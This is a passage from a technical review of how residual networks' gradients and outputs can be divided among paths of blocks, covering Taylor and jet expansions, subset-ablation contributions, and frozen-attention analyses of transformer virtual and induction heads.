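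### When the paths cancel

Fagnou and colleagues had a more basic problem with transformers. They trained a small 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture, which has 24 residual blocks if attention and MLP sublayers are counted separately. Their method diverged when they used the natural split, which separates the skip connection from the block. They believe this happened because the layers learn to cancel part of what the skip connection passes on.

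A simplified example shows why that would be a serious problem. Suppose each of the 24 blocks only subtracts a fifth of its input, so that every Jᵢ is −0.2 times the identity. The true gradient at the input is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.005, times the gradient at the output. The path sum starts with 1 for the direct path. The 24 paths of length one add −4.8, the 276 paths of length two add 11.0, and the next two lengths add −16.2 and 17.0. These large terms almost entirely cancel in the full sum, so stopping at length two, three or four gives a total more than 1,000 times too large in magnitude, and at length three the sign is also wrong.

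Fagnou and colleagues fixed the divergence by counting 0.2 of the skip connection as part of the block, which left 0.8 for the skip. This doesn't change the network or its full gradient, but the contributions of the long paths become small and the method works. They chose 0.2 with little tuning and used 0.8 for a different transformer, RoBERTa. They left the question of why the change is necessary to future work.

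The gradient is therefore an exact sum over paths, but each path's share depends on how one separates the block from the skip connection. The natural split seems to work well in a ResNet. In a transformer, any claim that the gradient flows mostly through paths of some length needs to include the split used to measure it.

### Long chains without a long gradient

Even if long paths carry no gradient, the trained network can still rely on long chains of blocks. Wu and colleagues explain how this can happen with two blocks. If the gradient vanishes whenever it passes back through block 2, block 1 learns only from the direct route to the output and receives no information about how its output affects block 2. But block 2 still receives block 1's output on every forward pass and learns to use it as preprocessed input. The trained network therefore computes in two steps, although no gradient ever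 passed through both.

The same applies to the networks that Fagnou and colleagues trained with four rounds, because every image went through all 54 blocks even though the gradients passed through at most four. The retraining experiment of Veit and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because a network trained with 23 blocks at a time may still combine more than 23 when all 54 are active.

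Evidence from trained models suggests that combinations of many blocks matter. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two ResNets trained on ImageNet, with 8 and 16 blocks, with every possible subset of blocks switched on. They then calculated how much each set of blocks contributes jointly to the output, beyond what its smaller subsets already account for. The contributions, measured by their squared size, peaked at sets of 5 blocks in the 8-block network and 10 in the 16-block network. Both peaks lie above half the depth, where the gradient results would suggest very little contribution. A trained ResNet therefore need not favour short combinations in its output, although networks this shallow can't show whether sets of 30 blocks matter in a 54-block model.

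## Can a nonlinear network's output be divided among its paths?

Unlike the gradient, the output does not split automatically into one term per path. Each block applies its function to the sum of everything that reaches it, and a nonlinear function of a sum generally differs from the sum of the function applied to each term. How much of the output comes from paths of a given length therefore depends on the method used to divide it, and researchers have tried several.

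### A two-block example

Two residual blocks with input x compute

y₂ = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

If the output were a sum over the four paths, it would instead be

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x))

Suppose that x is 3, that block 1 outputs 0.5 when it receives 3, and that block 2 squares its input. The network then computes 3 + 0.5 + 3.5² = 15.75, while the sum over paths is 3 + 0.5 + 9 + 0.25 = 12.75. The difference of 3 is the cross term 2 × 3 × 0.5. It arises only because block 2 receives x and f₁(x) added together, so there is no more reason to assign it to the path that skips block 1 than to the path that goes through it.

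The rule fails even for a block that is linear apart from an added constant. Half of all paths go through the last block, so the sum over paths would count its constant 2ⁿ⁻¹ times instead of once.

A transformer layer is (Id + MLP) ∘ (Id + Attention), where Id passes the input on unchanged and ∘ means applying the right-hand function first. Multiplying out the brackets into four terms, as if they held numbers, is an easy mistake. For any functions, (f + g) ∘ h equals f ∘ h + g ∘ h, but f ∘ (g + h) equals f ∘ g + f ∘ h only if f is linear, and the MLP is not. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, also write loosely that residual networks "naturally decompose into a sum of paths", although their method doesn't depend on this claim.

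### Sums at each block, or copies for each path

There are two correct ways to lay out the paths, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set them side by side. The factorised view connects every component directly to all the later ones, so that each block receives the sum of all earlier outputs. The output is then

yₙ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ₋₁)

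This sum is exact, but it has only n + 1 terms, or 55 for a ResNet with 54 blocks. Chen and colleagues likewise note that the number of terms in the output grows linearly with depth, while the number of gradient paths grows exponentially. The factorised view divides the output among blocks but gives no information about path length, because the term for block 54 depends on the 53 blocks before it.

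The treeified view does separate the paths. Wherever a component's output goes to more than one place, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make a copy of the component for each destination, and they continue until every path has its own copy of the input. For two blocks this gives

f₂(f₁(x₃) + x₂) + f₁(x₁) + x₀

The four x's all have the same value, and the subscripts only label the paths. Block 1 now appears twice. In general, n blocks become 2ⁿ − 1 block copies, with 2ⁿ copies of the input. The tree computes the same function as the network, but x₂ and x₃ are both inside f₂, so the output is not a sum of four separate pieces.

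The tree is useful because it lets an experimenter change the input of one path without changing the others, a technique known as path patching. The separate effects of such changes don't sum to their joint effect either. In the example, suppose we replace the input 3 with 1 on some of the paths, and block 1 outputs 2 when it receives 1. Changing only x₃ raises block 2's output from 12.25 to 25, and changing only x₂ lowers it to 2.25. These effects, +12.75 and −10, sum to +2.75, but changing both lowers the output to 9, a change of −3.25.

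Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found something similar in a real network, a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. They studied its induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", these heads raise the probability of "B". An attention head's query and key inputs together determine which positions it copies from, and its value input supplies what it copies. For each input, the researchers kept only the short routes that the simplest explanation of induction requires, and fed an unrelated text into the rest.

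On their scale, 100% means that the model's loss (its prediction error) stays the same on every example, and 0% means that the model does no better than when every path through the induction heads receives the unrelated text. Restricting the value input alone scored 64.1%, the query input 48.7% and the key input 53.3%. These scores fall short of 100% by a total of 134 percentage points, but restricting all three inputs together left a shortfall of only 72 points. The scale averages absolute changes in the loss, so the shortfalls need not add up exactly, but the gap is too large for us to assign each route a fixed share.

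Treeifying a network is also often intractable because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left treeified experiments out of their study for this reason.

Normalisation causes a further problem because it divides by a standard deviation. *Revisiting Vision Transformer from the View of Path Ensemble* (2023) redraws a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images, as a set of parallel paths, one more than it has blocks. If each path is divided by its own standard deviation, a path that contributes a hundredth of the stream comes out as large as one that contributes most of it, and the redrawn network is not equivalent to the original. The two are equivalent if all the paths share the standard deviation from the full run. Studies that freeze a transformer's attention patterns also use the standard deviation from the full run.

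### A series in the size of the blocks

A Taylor series estimates a function's value near a point from its value and derivatives at that point. For the block that squares its input, f₂(3.5) = f₂(3) + f₂′(3) × 0.5 + ½ f₂″(3) × 0.5² = 9 + 3 + 0.25. The cross term, f₂′(3) × 0.5, is the derivative of block 2 multiplied by the output of block 1.

Dherin and Munn apply this to a whole network in what they call the Residual Expansion Theorem. With their scaling factor λ, block i computes z + λFᵢ(z). If z is the encoded input and R(z) is the result after all n blocks, then

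R(z) = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³)

The first sum runs over all blocks and the second over all pairs with i before j. O(λ³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as λ³. The proof adds one block at a time. Block n receives z plus some terms that contain λ, and expanding Fₙ around z gives a term F′ₙ(z)Fᵢ(z) for each earlier block i. The network's final layer is linear apart from a constant, so the output has an expansion of the same form.

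The terms without λ belong to the direct path. The order-1 terms belong to the n paths that enter one block, and at order 2 there is one term for each pair of blocks, just as there is one path for each pair. But F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) is only a linearised version of the composition Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)). In the composition, block j receives only the output of block i. The linearised term is the rate at which block j's output changes when a little of block i's output is added to z. In the example, the linearised term is 3 and the composition is 0.25.

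From order 3 on, the terms no longer even match paths one to one. Two blocks already produce the term ½λ³F″₂(z)[F₁(z), F₁(z)], which uses block 1's output twice. With three blocks there is also a term in F″₃(z)[F₁(z), F₂(z)], which involves all three blocks but isn't a chain of three, because block 3 combines two outputs that reached it by separate routes. This is why Dherin and Munn give C(n, k) only as a lower bound on the number of terms at order k. They describe the terms beyond order 2 as much harder to interpret.

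The series also requires smooth blocks, and the ReLU function has a kink at zero. Suppose block 2 is a ReLU, x is 1 and block 1 outputs −3. The slope of ReLU at 1 is 1, so the series gives 1 − 3 = −2, whereas ReLU(1 − 3) is 0. Adding more terms doesn't help, because all the higher derivatives at 1 are zero. The series works as long as the earlier blocks don't push any ReLU's input across zero, but Dherin and Munn don't estimate how often inputs cross zero in their own networks, which use ReLUs.

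### Is adding depth equivalent to enlarging an ensemble?

Dherin and Munn claim that increasing depth is mathematically equivalent to expanding the size of the implicit ensemble. They prove something narrower, because their expansion leaves an O(λ³) remainder, which becomes negligible as λ shrinks towards zero in a fixed network. Ordinary ResNets and transformers have λ = 1, so every power of λ is also 1, and whether the later terms matter depends entirely on how large the blocks' outputs are and how curved the blocks are. In the example, stopping at order 2 leaves out only 0.25 of 15.75. If block 1's output were 5 instead of 0.5, the same truncation would leave out 25 of 72.

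The members of the proposed ensemble are also unusual models. The order-1 member for block 40 applies that block directly to the encoded input, but in training block 40 only received a stream that 39 other blocks had already changed. The order-2 members contain derivatives of blocks, so they aren't smaller networks that someone could have trained separately. And an ensemble averages its members, whereas a network with λ = 1 adds them. Setting λ = 1/n turns the order-1 sum into an average, and Dherin and Munn spell out the ensemble reading for this case.

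Lu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond*, had already derived the expansion to second order for a network of L blocks with a factor of 1/L in front of each one. There are C(L, k) terms of order k, each with coefficient 1/Lᵏ, so the size of order k falls off as 1/k!. They suggested that a few leading orders could approximate a deep network, which motivated their comparison of deep ResNets with networks of a single hidden layer. The argument is sound for networks with that scaling, which standard ResNets don't have.

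### How the scale changes path length

A rough calculation shows how path lengths depend on λ. Suppose that each block's output, before scaling, is as large as its input, and ignore the extra terms from order 3 on. If all the terms point in the same direction, the terms of order k add up to C(n, k)λᵏ. This is the same sum as for the gradient, with λ in place of the gain r, so path lengths again follow a binomial distribution, with success probability λ/(1 + λ).

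When λ = 1/n and n is large, the size of order k tends to 1/k!. The sizes 1, 1, ½, ⅙ and so on add up to e, or about 2.72, and orders 0 to 2 make up 2.5 of that, or 92%. Such a network is shallow in Veit and colleagues' sense, however many blocks it has. With λ = 1/√n and n = 100, aligned terms centre near length 9.

If the terms have unrelated directions, their squared sizes add, and the success probability becomes λ²/(1 + λ²). For a network of 100 blocks, the two assumptions give:

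| Scale λ | Mean length, terms aligned | Output size relative to direct path | Mean length, directions unrelated | Output size relative to direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10³⁰ | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 1/√n = 0.1 | 9.1 | 13,800 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1/n = 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.01 | 1.005 |

The row for λ = 1 shows the combinatorial explosion that Dherin and Munn blame for the instability of very deep networks. The other two rows show why people disagree about the right scale. If the terms line up, 1/n keeps the output under control, while 1/√n lets it grow 13,800-fold. If their directions are unrelated, 1/√n already keeps the output stable, and 1/n leaves the blocks contributing almost nothing. A randomly initialised network is close to the unrelated case, but training can move it away from that case, so neither column describes a trained network reliably.

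### Training with smaller blocks

Dherin and Munn tested the scales on CIFAR-10 with networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 residual blocks. Each block had two convolutions with a ReLU between them, and all the blocks worked at the same image size. They trained every network for about 200 passes through the data, tried a range of learning rates (the size of each update) and reported the best average test accuracy over five runs:

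| Network | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, with batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| λ = 1, no normalisation | 85.2% | failed | failed |
| λ = 1/√n, no normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| λ = 1/n, no normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |

Scaling replaces much of what normalisation does, since both scaled versions trained at depths where the unscaled network failed. Comparisons within the last column are fair, but the drop from 100 to 1,000 blocks mixes the effects of depth and width, because Dherin and Munn gave the 1,000-block networks 128 channels per layer instead of 256 because of limited memory.

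The gap between 1/√n and 1/n grows from almost nothing at 10 blocks to 1.5 percentage points at 100 and 5.3 at 1,000. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n suppresses the higher orders too strongly. This fits the calculation above, where the mean path length stays at about one block at any depth under 1/n, but grows from 2.4 blocks at n = 10 to 31 at n = 1,000 under 1/√n with aligned terms. If they are right, a network confined to paths of one or two blocks is less accurate than it would be with longer ones.

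Another explanation, which the accuracy figures can't rule out, is that the blocks in the network with λ = 1/n learned too slowly. The factor λ multiplies both the gradient that reaches a block's weights and the effect of a change in those weights on the output. At the same learning rate, an update to a block in the 1,000-block network therefore moves the output a thousand times less with λ = 1/n than with λ = 1/√n. Dherin and Munn tried learning rates only up to 0.5, which may not have been high enough to compensate.

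In a separate experiment with 16 blocks and a fixed learning rate of 0.3, they varied λ in small steps. With λ = 0, which leaves only the direct path, the network couldn't fit even its training images. Test accuracy rose with λ up to 1/√n, which is 0.25 here, and training diverged at every larger value they tried. But a 10-block network with λ = 1 did train when they could choose the learning rate, so 1/√n is probably not a hard limit at this depth.

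Dherin and Munn also measured how strongly each trained network's output responds to small changes in its input, which they call geometric complexity. As λ increased, this quantity first rose and then fell, so the networks with the largest workable λ were both more accurate and smoother than those with intermediate values. The fall is surprising because more high-order terms might be expected to make a network's behaviour more complicated, and they leave the reason to future work.

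### What batch normalisation does to the scale

Ordinary ResNets are defined with λ = 1, but the batch normalisation inside each block acts as a hidden scaling factor at the start of training. De and Smith derive this from the variance of the signal, which is roughly its squared size. When the weights are random and centred on zero, a block's output is uncorrelated with its input, so adding the two also adds their variances.

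Without normalisation, a block's output has the same variance as its input, so the stream's variance doubles at every block and grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ over 100 blocks. With normalisation, each block rescales its input to variance 1, and its output has a variance of about 1. The stream's variance therefore grows by about one unit per block. It is about ℓ at the input to block ℓ, so that block adds about 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance after it, and the skip connection dominates more in deeper blocks.

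We can turn these shares into path lengths if we ignore the nonlinearity. At initialisation the paths are uncorrelated, so we can treat block ℓ's share of the variance as the probability that a path enters it. The mean length is then ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, or 3.6 blocks in a 54-block network and only 6.5 in a 1,000-block one. De and Smith don't make this calculation, and it applies only to untrained networks, but it shows how a ResNet with λ = 1 can start training with very short effective paths.

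To test whether the scaling is what matters, De and Smith removed normalisation from a wide ResNet and put a single trainable number α at the end of each block, a method they call SkipInit. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 at three depths, with d standing for the number of residual blocks:

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
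| α starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| α starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| No α, each block's output and skip connection divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

In the last row, dividing the sum by √2 keeps the signal at a constant size on the forward pass. But the block and the skip connection still contribute equally, so the mean path length stays at half the depth, and the 1,000-layer network failed to train. De and Smith conclude that a stable forward signal isn't enough and that the blocks have to start out small compared with the skip connection. They also found that very deep networks were untrainable with versions of batch normalisation that don't shrink the blocks this way, such as those that also normalise the skip path.

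When α starts at 0, only the direct path contributes at first, and the network can't classify images well with that path alone. Since the network reached 94.3% at 1,000 layers, α must have grown during training, bringing longer paths into use. Short paths at initialisation therefore make deep networks trainable, but we can't infer from them how long the paths are in the trained model.

### Expanding around several points

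A Taylor series around the encoded input treats the earlier blocks as small disturbances. The jet expansions of Chen and colleagues are more flexible. A jet is a Taylor series cut off after a chosen order and treated as a function of its centre, the point around which it is expanded. Chen and colleagues use several centres at once, with weights that add up to 1.

For the two-block network, the natural centres are x and f₁(x). The expansion around x stands for the path that skips block 1, and the expansion around f₁(x) stands for the path that enters it. Both estimate the same quantity, f₂(x + f₁(x)), which is 12.25 in the example. With equal weights, the result depends on the order:

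| Order | Estimate around x = 3 | Estimate around f₁(x) = 0.5 | Weighted sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.25 | 4.625 | 7.625 |
| 1 | 12 | 3.25 | 7.625 | 4.625 |
| 2 | 12.25 | 12.25 | 12.25 | 0 |

At order 2 the remainder is zero because the block is quadratic. But both expansions then equal the full output, so each path's share is just the weight we gave it. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would divide the output as exactly as 0.5 and 0.5, so the division doesn't show which path matters more.

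The method then repeats the step for the final normalisation and unembedding, using the pieces from the previous step as new centres, which gives one term for each of the four paths. Applying the method to every block in a network of L blocks gives 2ᴸ terms plus a remainder. The terms and remainder always sum to the network's output, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over.

Chen and colleagues describe the expansions as ways to rewrite a network rather than approximate it. They note that the expansions aren't unique and that the remainder needn't vanish as the order grows. It does vanish for linear networks, whatever the weights, and in some other special cases, such as the quadratic block above. Otherwise, one can choose the weights to make the remainder as small as possible for a given input. Chen and colleagues treat both the weights and the order as settings to tune.

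In practice the expansions can still follow a model closely. Across 100 sentences and several GPT models, Chen and colleagues found that the expansions' logits often had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the model's own, though results varied between model families. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so the logits can score 1 and still be the wrong size. The tests also used expansions with a single centre or one centre per block, rather than all 2ᴸ paths. The logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final decoding step to the stream at an intermediate layer, is a jet expansion of order 0 with that stream as its only centre.

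Chen and colleagues also used the expansions to guess what particular components do. In OLMo-7B, an open language model, they picked out four heads in the first attention layer that seemed to promote certain phrases, and then removed each one. The logits fell in every case, but by amounts ranging from 0.157 down to 0.0001. They think other parts of the model may do the same job, and they had only looked at some of the paths through each head. Under either explanation, the terms in an expansion are useful for finding possible effects but don't reliably show how large those effects are.

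### Dividing the output by switching blocks off

The remaining approach needs neither derivatives nor weights. It uses the joint contributions that Yan and colleagues calculated by running every subset of a network's blocks. For two blocks, the joint contribution is

output with both − output with block 1 only − output with block 2 only + output with neither

In the example this is 15.75 − 3.5 − 12 + 3 = 3.25, which combines the cross term of 3 with the 0.25 from the composition. The whole output is 3 + 0.5 + 9 + 3.25 = 15.75. The same inclusion–exclusion formula, known as Möbius inversion, works for any number of blocks, and the contributions always sum exactly to the full output.

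A ResNet may lose accuracy gradually when blocks are removed, as an ensemble does when it loses members, but its output is not close to the sum or average of its subnetworks' outputs. In ResNet-18, which has 8 blocks, summing the logits of all 256 subnetworks gave a result 79 times too large. Averaging them, as in a real ensemble, gave the same top class as the full model for only 0.6% of images, where chance is 0.1%. For ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks and 65,536 subnetworks, the average and the full model agreed on 2.5% of images.

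The exact contributions peaked above half the depth in both networks, but unrelated random outputs would produce a similar peak, so this may be only weak evidence for long combinations. Yan and colleagues don't make this comparison. The contribution of a set of k blocks adds and subtracts 2ᵏ different outputs. If those outputs were unrelated random numbers of equal variance, the squared contributions at order k would total C(n, k) × 2ᵏ, which gives large sets more weight. For 8 blocks, random numbers would give a mean order of 5.3 and put 72% of the total at orders 4 to 6. Yan and colleagues measured a mean of 5.0 and a share of 71.6% for the logit of the predicted class. For 16 blocks, the mean is 10.7 for random numbers and 9.9 for the network.

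The peak is therefore close to where it would be for a function with no structure, so we can't take its position as the typical length of the network's computations. The result is still evidence that a few low-order terms don't describe the trained network well. If they did, most of the total would lie at low orders, but sets of up to three blocks accounted for only 14% of it in ResNet-18. A few important sets aren't enough either. Keeping the 128 largest of the 255 contributions captured 99.7% of the total squared size for the full set of logits, but it changed the predicted class for about one image in eight.

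Yan and colleagues also multiplied every block's output in a trained network by the same λ, without retraining. They prove that a set of k blocks contributes at most a constant times λᵏ if the blocks are smooth, a condition that ReLU networks meet only approximately. As λ went from 1 to 0.1, the mean order in ResNet-18 fell from 5.0 to 1.1, and the share of sets of up to three blocks rose from 14% to 99.7%. The network kept 94% of its original predictions at λ = 0.95, 73% at 0.8 and only 5% at 0.5.

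Dherin and Munn's small-λ networks worked because they used that scale from the start of training, so their blocks could adapt to it. A network trained with λ = 1 depends on its blocks acting at full strength, and at that scale the short series is not guaranteed to be accurate.

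## How much of a transformer's output comes from short paths?

An attention head is easier to divide among paths than a ResNet block because its only nonlinearity is in how the text determines which positions the head reads. If researchers hold those positions fixed, the output of a transformer built only from attention layers is exactly a sum of one term per path. Two 2021 studies used this sum to compare short and long paths, and both found that short paths contributed most to the models' predictions. Their evidence comes from small models, though, and fixing the positions leaves out much of what later layers take from earlier ones.

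### Freezing the attention patterns

At each position in the text, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then multiplies the stream at each position by a fixed matrix W and adds up the results according to the weights. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and xⱼ is the stream at j, the head's output at position i is

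Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

An attention head's output would be linear in the residual stream if the attention weights didn't also depend on the stream. If we ignore normalisation, doubling the stream doubles both the queries and the keys, which quadruples the attention scores and sharpens the attention pattern.

Elhage and colleagues remove this dependence by running the model twice, recording every attention pattern in the first run and forcing the model to use those patterns in the second. The output stays the same because the model would have computed these patterns anyway, but every head is now a linear function of the stream. They study models without MLPs and leave out normalisation, which only rescales the stream if its scale is also fixed.

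For a two-layer model, let E be the embedding, U the unembedding, and H₁ and H₂ the summed heads of each layer with their patterns frozen. The logits come from applying this product to the tokens:

U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E + UH₂H₁E

Every factor is linear, so the product expands exactly. With 12 heads in each layer, the right-hand side contains one direct path, 24 single heads and 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 169 terms.

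The direct path, UE, moves no information between positions, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

A single head can also use one earlier token. In patterns of the form "A … B C", the head attends from B back to A and raises the logit of C. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams, and they describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of one model for adjacent tokens and several for skip-trigrams. In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads seemed mainly to copy, raising the logits of the tokens they attended to.

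In a path of length one through an attention head, the current token affects only how much the head attends to the earlier token, and the earlier token alone determines which logits go up. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors like these in trained heads.

The pairs of heads in UH₂H₁E are the virtual attention heads. The attention pattern of each pair is the product of the two heads' patterns. If both heads give 80% of their weight to the previous token and 20% to the current one, the virtual head gives 64% to the token two places back, 32% to the previous token and 4% to the current one. The pair can therefore move information from a token that neither head attends to. In principle, such pairs could also combine more abstract patterns, for example to find the subject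 of the previous clause.

### Measuring each order

A virtual head exists only in the expanded formula, so researchers can't switch it off like an ordinary head. Computing all the terms separately would also take far too long in a deep model. Elhage and colleagues instead limit the path length by replacing each head's output with its output from an earlier run.

For two layers, the procedure takes four runs. The last column shows a toy case in which the embedding is the number 1, the layer-1 head multiplies its input by 0.5, and the layer-2 head multiplies its input by 0.4.

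| Run | What the experimenter adds to the stream in place of each head's output | Paths that reach the logits | Final stream in the toy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing replaced; save the attention patterns | All | 2.1 |
| 2 | Zero | Direct path | 1 |
| 3 | The output saved in run 2 | Direct path and single heads | 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| 4 | The output saved in run 3 | All, including virtual heads | 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 |

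Runs 2 to 4 use the frozen patterns from run 1. In run 2, each head reads a stream that contains only the embedding, so the saved outputs are 0.5 and 0.4. In run 3, the layer-2 head reads 1 + 0.5, and its output rises to 0.6. The experimenter saves this number but doesn't add it to the stream until run 4. The final stream is 0.2 larger in run 4 than in run 3, and this difference is the contribution of the virtual head, 0.5 × 0.4.

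Elhage and colleagues recorded the model's loss in each of these runs and took the drop from one run to the next as the marginal effect of that order. Like the rounds of Highway backpropagation, these runs extend a sum by one block at a time, but they work on the output rather than the gradient. The method also takes little compute, since a 12-layer attention-only model would need 14 runs, even though it has trillions of paths through its heads.

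Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads in their two-layer model together had only a small marginal effect on the loss. Measuring them together was useful because many virtual heads could matter collectively even if each one was negligible. They concluded that efforts to understand such a model should focus on the direct path and the single heads, particularly those in layer 2. They speculated that virtual heads may matter much more in larger models, which have many more of them.

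The procedure adds the direct path first and the longer paths afterwards, so when short and long paths carry the same information, it attributes the resulting drop in loss to the short ones. A small drop in the loss at order 2 therefore shows that the model could do nearly as well without virtual heads, but not that they contribute little to the logits.

Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later reported a bug in the original study's diagram of how strongly each layer-2 head reads from each layer-1 head. The bug had made the diagram measure something else, and most heads seemed hardly to interact. The corrected version shows more interaction, mainly because two layer-2 heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only that diagram, so the measurement of the virtual heads still stands.

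### A path of length one that needs two layers

Heads can interact without forming a virtual head. A layer-2 head computes its values (the information it copies), queries and keys from the residual stream, so any of these may depend on the output of a layer-1 head. Elhage and colleagues call the three cases V-, Q- and K-composition. Only V-composition creates the paths UH₂H₁E. Q- and K-composition change where the layer-2 head attends, and the frozen attention pattern already includes that change.

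Induction heads depend on K-composition. Take the text "Ada Byron met Ada", after which an induction head should predict "Byron". In the simplest version, the work takes two steps:

- A head in layer 1 attends to the previous token and writes a label into the stream at each position: "preceded by Ada" at "Byron", "preceded by Byron" at "met", and so on.
- At the final "Ada", an induction head in layer 2 compares the current token with these labels. It finds a match at "Byron" and copies that token into the logits.

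Suppose that a match gives a score of 5 and every other position scores 0. The softmax function gives each position a weight proportional to e raised to its score, so "Byron" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%. Suppose also that full attention to a token would add 6 to its logit. The table shows two ways of removing the layer-1 head's output:

| Condition | Weight on "Byron" | Added to logit of "Byron" | Added to logit of "Ada" |
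|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98% | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer-1 head removed, patterns frozen | 98% | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer-1 head removed, patterns recomputed | 25% | 1.5 | 3.0 |

With the attention patterns frozen, removing the layer-1 head changes nothing. The whole prediction comes from a path of length one, from the embedding of "Byron" through the induction head to the logits. If the patterns are not frozen, removing the layer-1 head makes the induction head attend equally to all four positions, and the model predicts "Ada" because it occurs twice. The original prediction would therefore count as shallow in an analysis by path length, although it requires two layers working in sequence.

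The term-importance result has the same limitation. Run 3 adds only the direct path and the single heads, but those heads use attention patterns from the full run, so the result already includes any gain from Q- and K-composition. Elhage and colleagues state this explicitly, conclude only that V-composition is unimportant, and suggest that variants of the procedure could isolate the other two.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also expands the attention scores of a two-layer attention-only transformer, to trace how attention in layer 2 depends on layer 1. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, and in layer 2 both are sums over the direct path and the layer-1 heads. With 12 heads per layer, each layer-2 head has 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of paths. The simplest induction head mainly uses the pair that joins the direct path on the query side to a previous-token head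 on the key side. The scores split exactly into these terms, but the attention weights don't, because softmax is nonlinear.

The induction heads in the model also worked on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words tend to follow which wouldn't help there, so the test is good evidence that the heads were matching and copying.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that this dependence may not show up in a gradient. When an attention weight is near 98%, a small change in the matching score moves it only about a tenth as much as when the weight is near 25%. The gradient through the key is therefore weak when the head puts nearly all its weight on one token, so a weak gradient along a chain of layers doesn't prove that the chain is unimportant.

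In GPT-2, too, heads depend on one another through attention scores. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) examined a task in which the model must identify which of two people receives an object. It found that a few components usually account for an attention score when they are measured along suitable directions. It then built a graph whose edges link earlier heads to the scores of later heads. Most edges belonged to communication paths that affected GPT-2's performance on the task. Freezing the attention patterns would have hidden all of these links.

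### Why long attention paths might carry little

Dong and colleagues had derived the same kind of expansion earlier in 2021, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Let X be a table with one row for each token. The output of a network of attention layers is then

Σ P_path X W_path + a constant row

with one term for each path. P_path is the product of the attention patterns along the path and W_path is the product of its weight matrices. W_path doesn't depend on the text, but P_path does, and the patterns of different paths influence one another. The constant row is the same for every token.

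Each row of an attention pattern sums to 1, so P_path replaces every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. Repeated averaging makes the tokens more alike. If two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each puts 70% of its weight on itself and 30% on the other, the values become 0.3 and 0.7, then 0.42 and 0.58. Each step shrinks the difference to 40% of its previous size.

Dong and colleagues prove that in a network of pure attention, with no skip connections or MLPs, the differences shrink much faster than this. They measure them by subtracting from all the rows the single row that fits them best. Call the size of what remains r. If it starts small, one layer leaves at most c·r³, where c depends on the weights, the number of heads and the dimension of the queries and keys. After L layers, the bound is

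c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r^(3^L)

The cube arises because the tokens enter the calculation three times, as queries, keys and values. Each score multiplies a difference between queries by a difference between keys, so the attention pattern depends on the tokens' differences only to order r². The pattern is then applied to tokens that differ by r. As the tokens become more alike, the pattern becomes flatter, which makes them converge even faster.

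With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and about 7 billionths after three. Dong and colleagues call the decline doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth. In the limit, all the rows are identical and the table has rank one, so every token has the same representation. Adding layers doesn't prevent this, because the number of paths grows exponentially while each path degenerates doubly exponentially.

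The proof guarantees collapse only if c·r² is below 1. With c = 1 and r = 2, the bound grows with each layer, so it no longer guarantees collapse. In experiments, Dong and colleagues found collapse to be much more widespread than the bound guarantees.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of removing skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. Without skip connections, the tokens quickly became alike in both trained and untrained models. The MLPs didn't prevent this, although in theory they can slow the collapse by stretching the differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues caution that the trained models' MLPs had not been trained on inputs like these, so a model retrained without skip connections might collapse more slowly.

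A smaller experiment trained one transformer layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then applied the layer repeatedly to its own output. Without skip connections or an MLP, the points converged instead of following their arcs. This convergence was strong with 32 hidden dimensions and hardly visible with 128, as the theory predicts for larger weights. Adding either a skip connection or an MLP slowed or stopped it.

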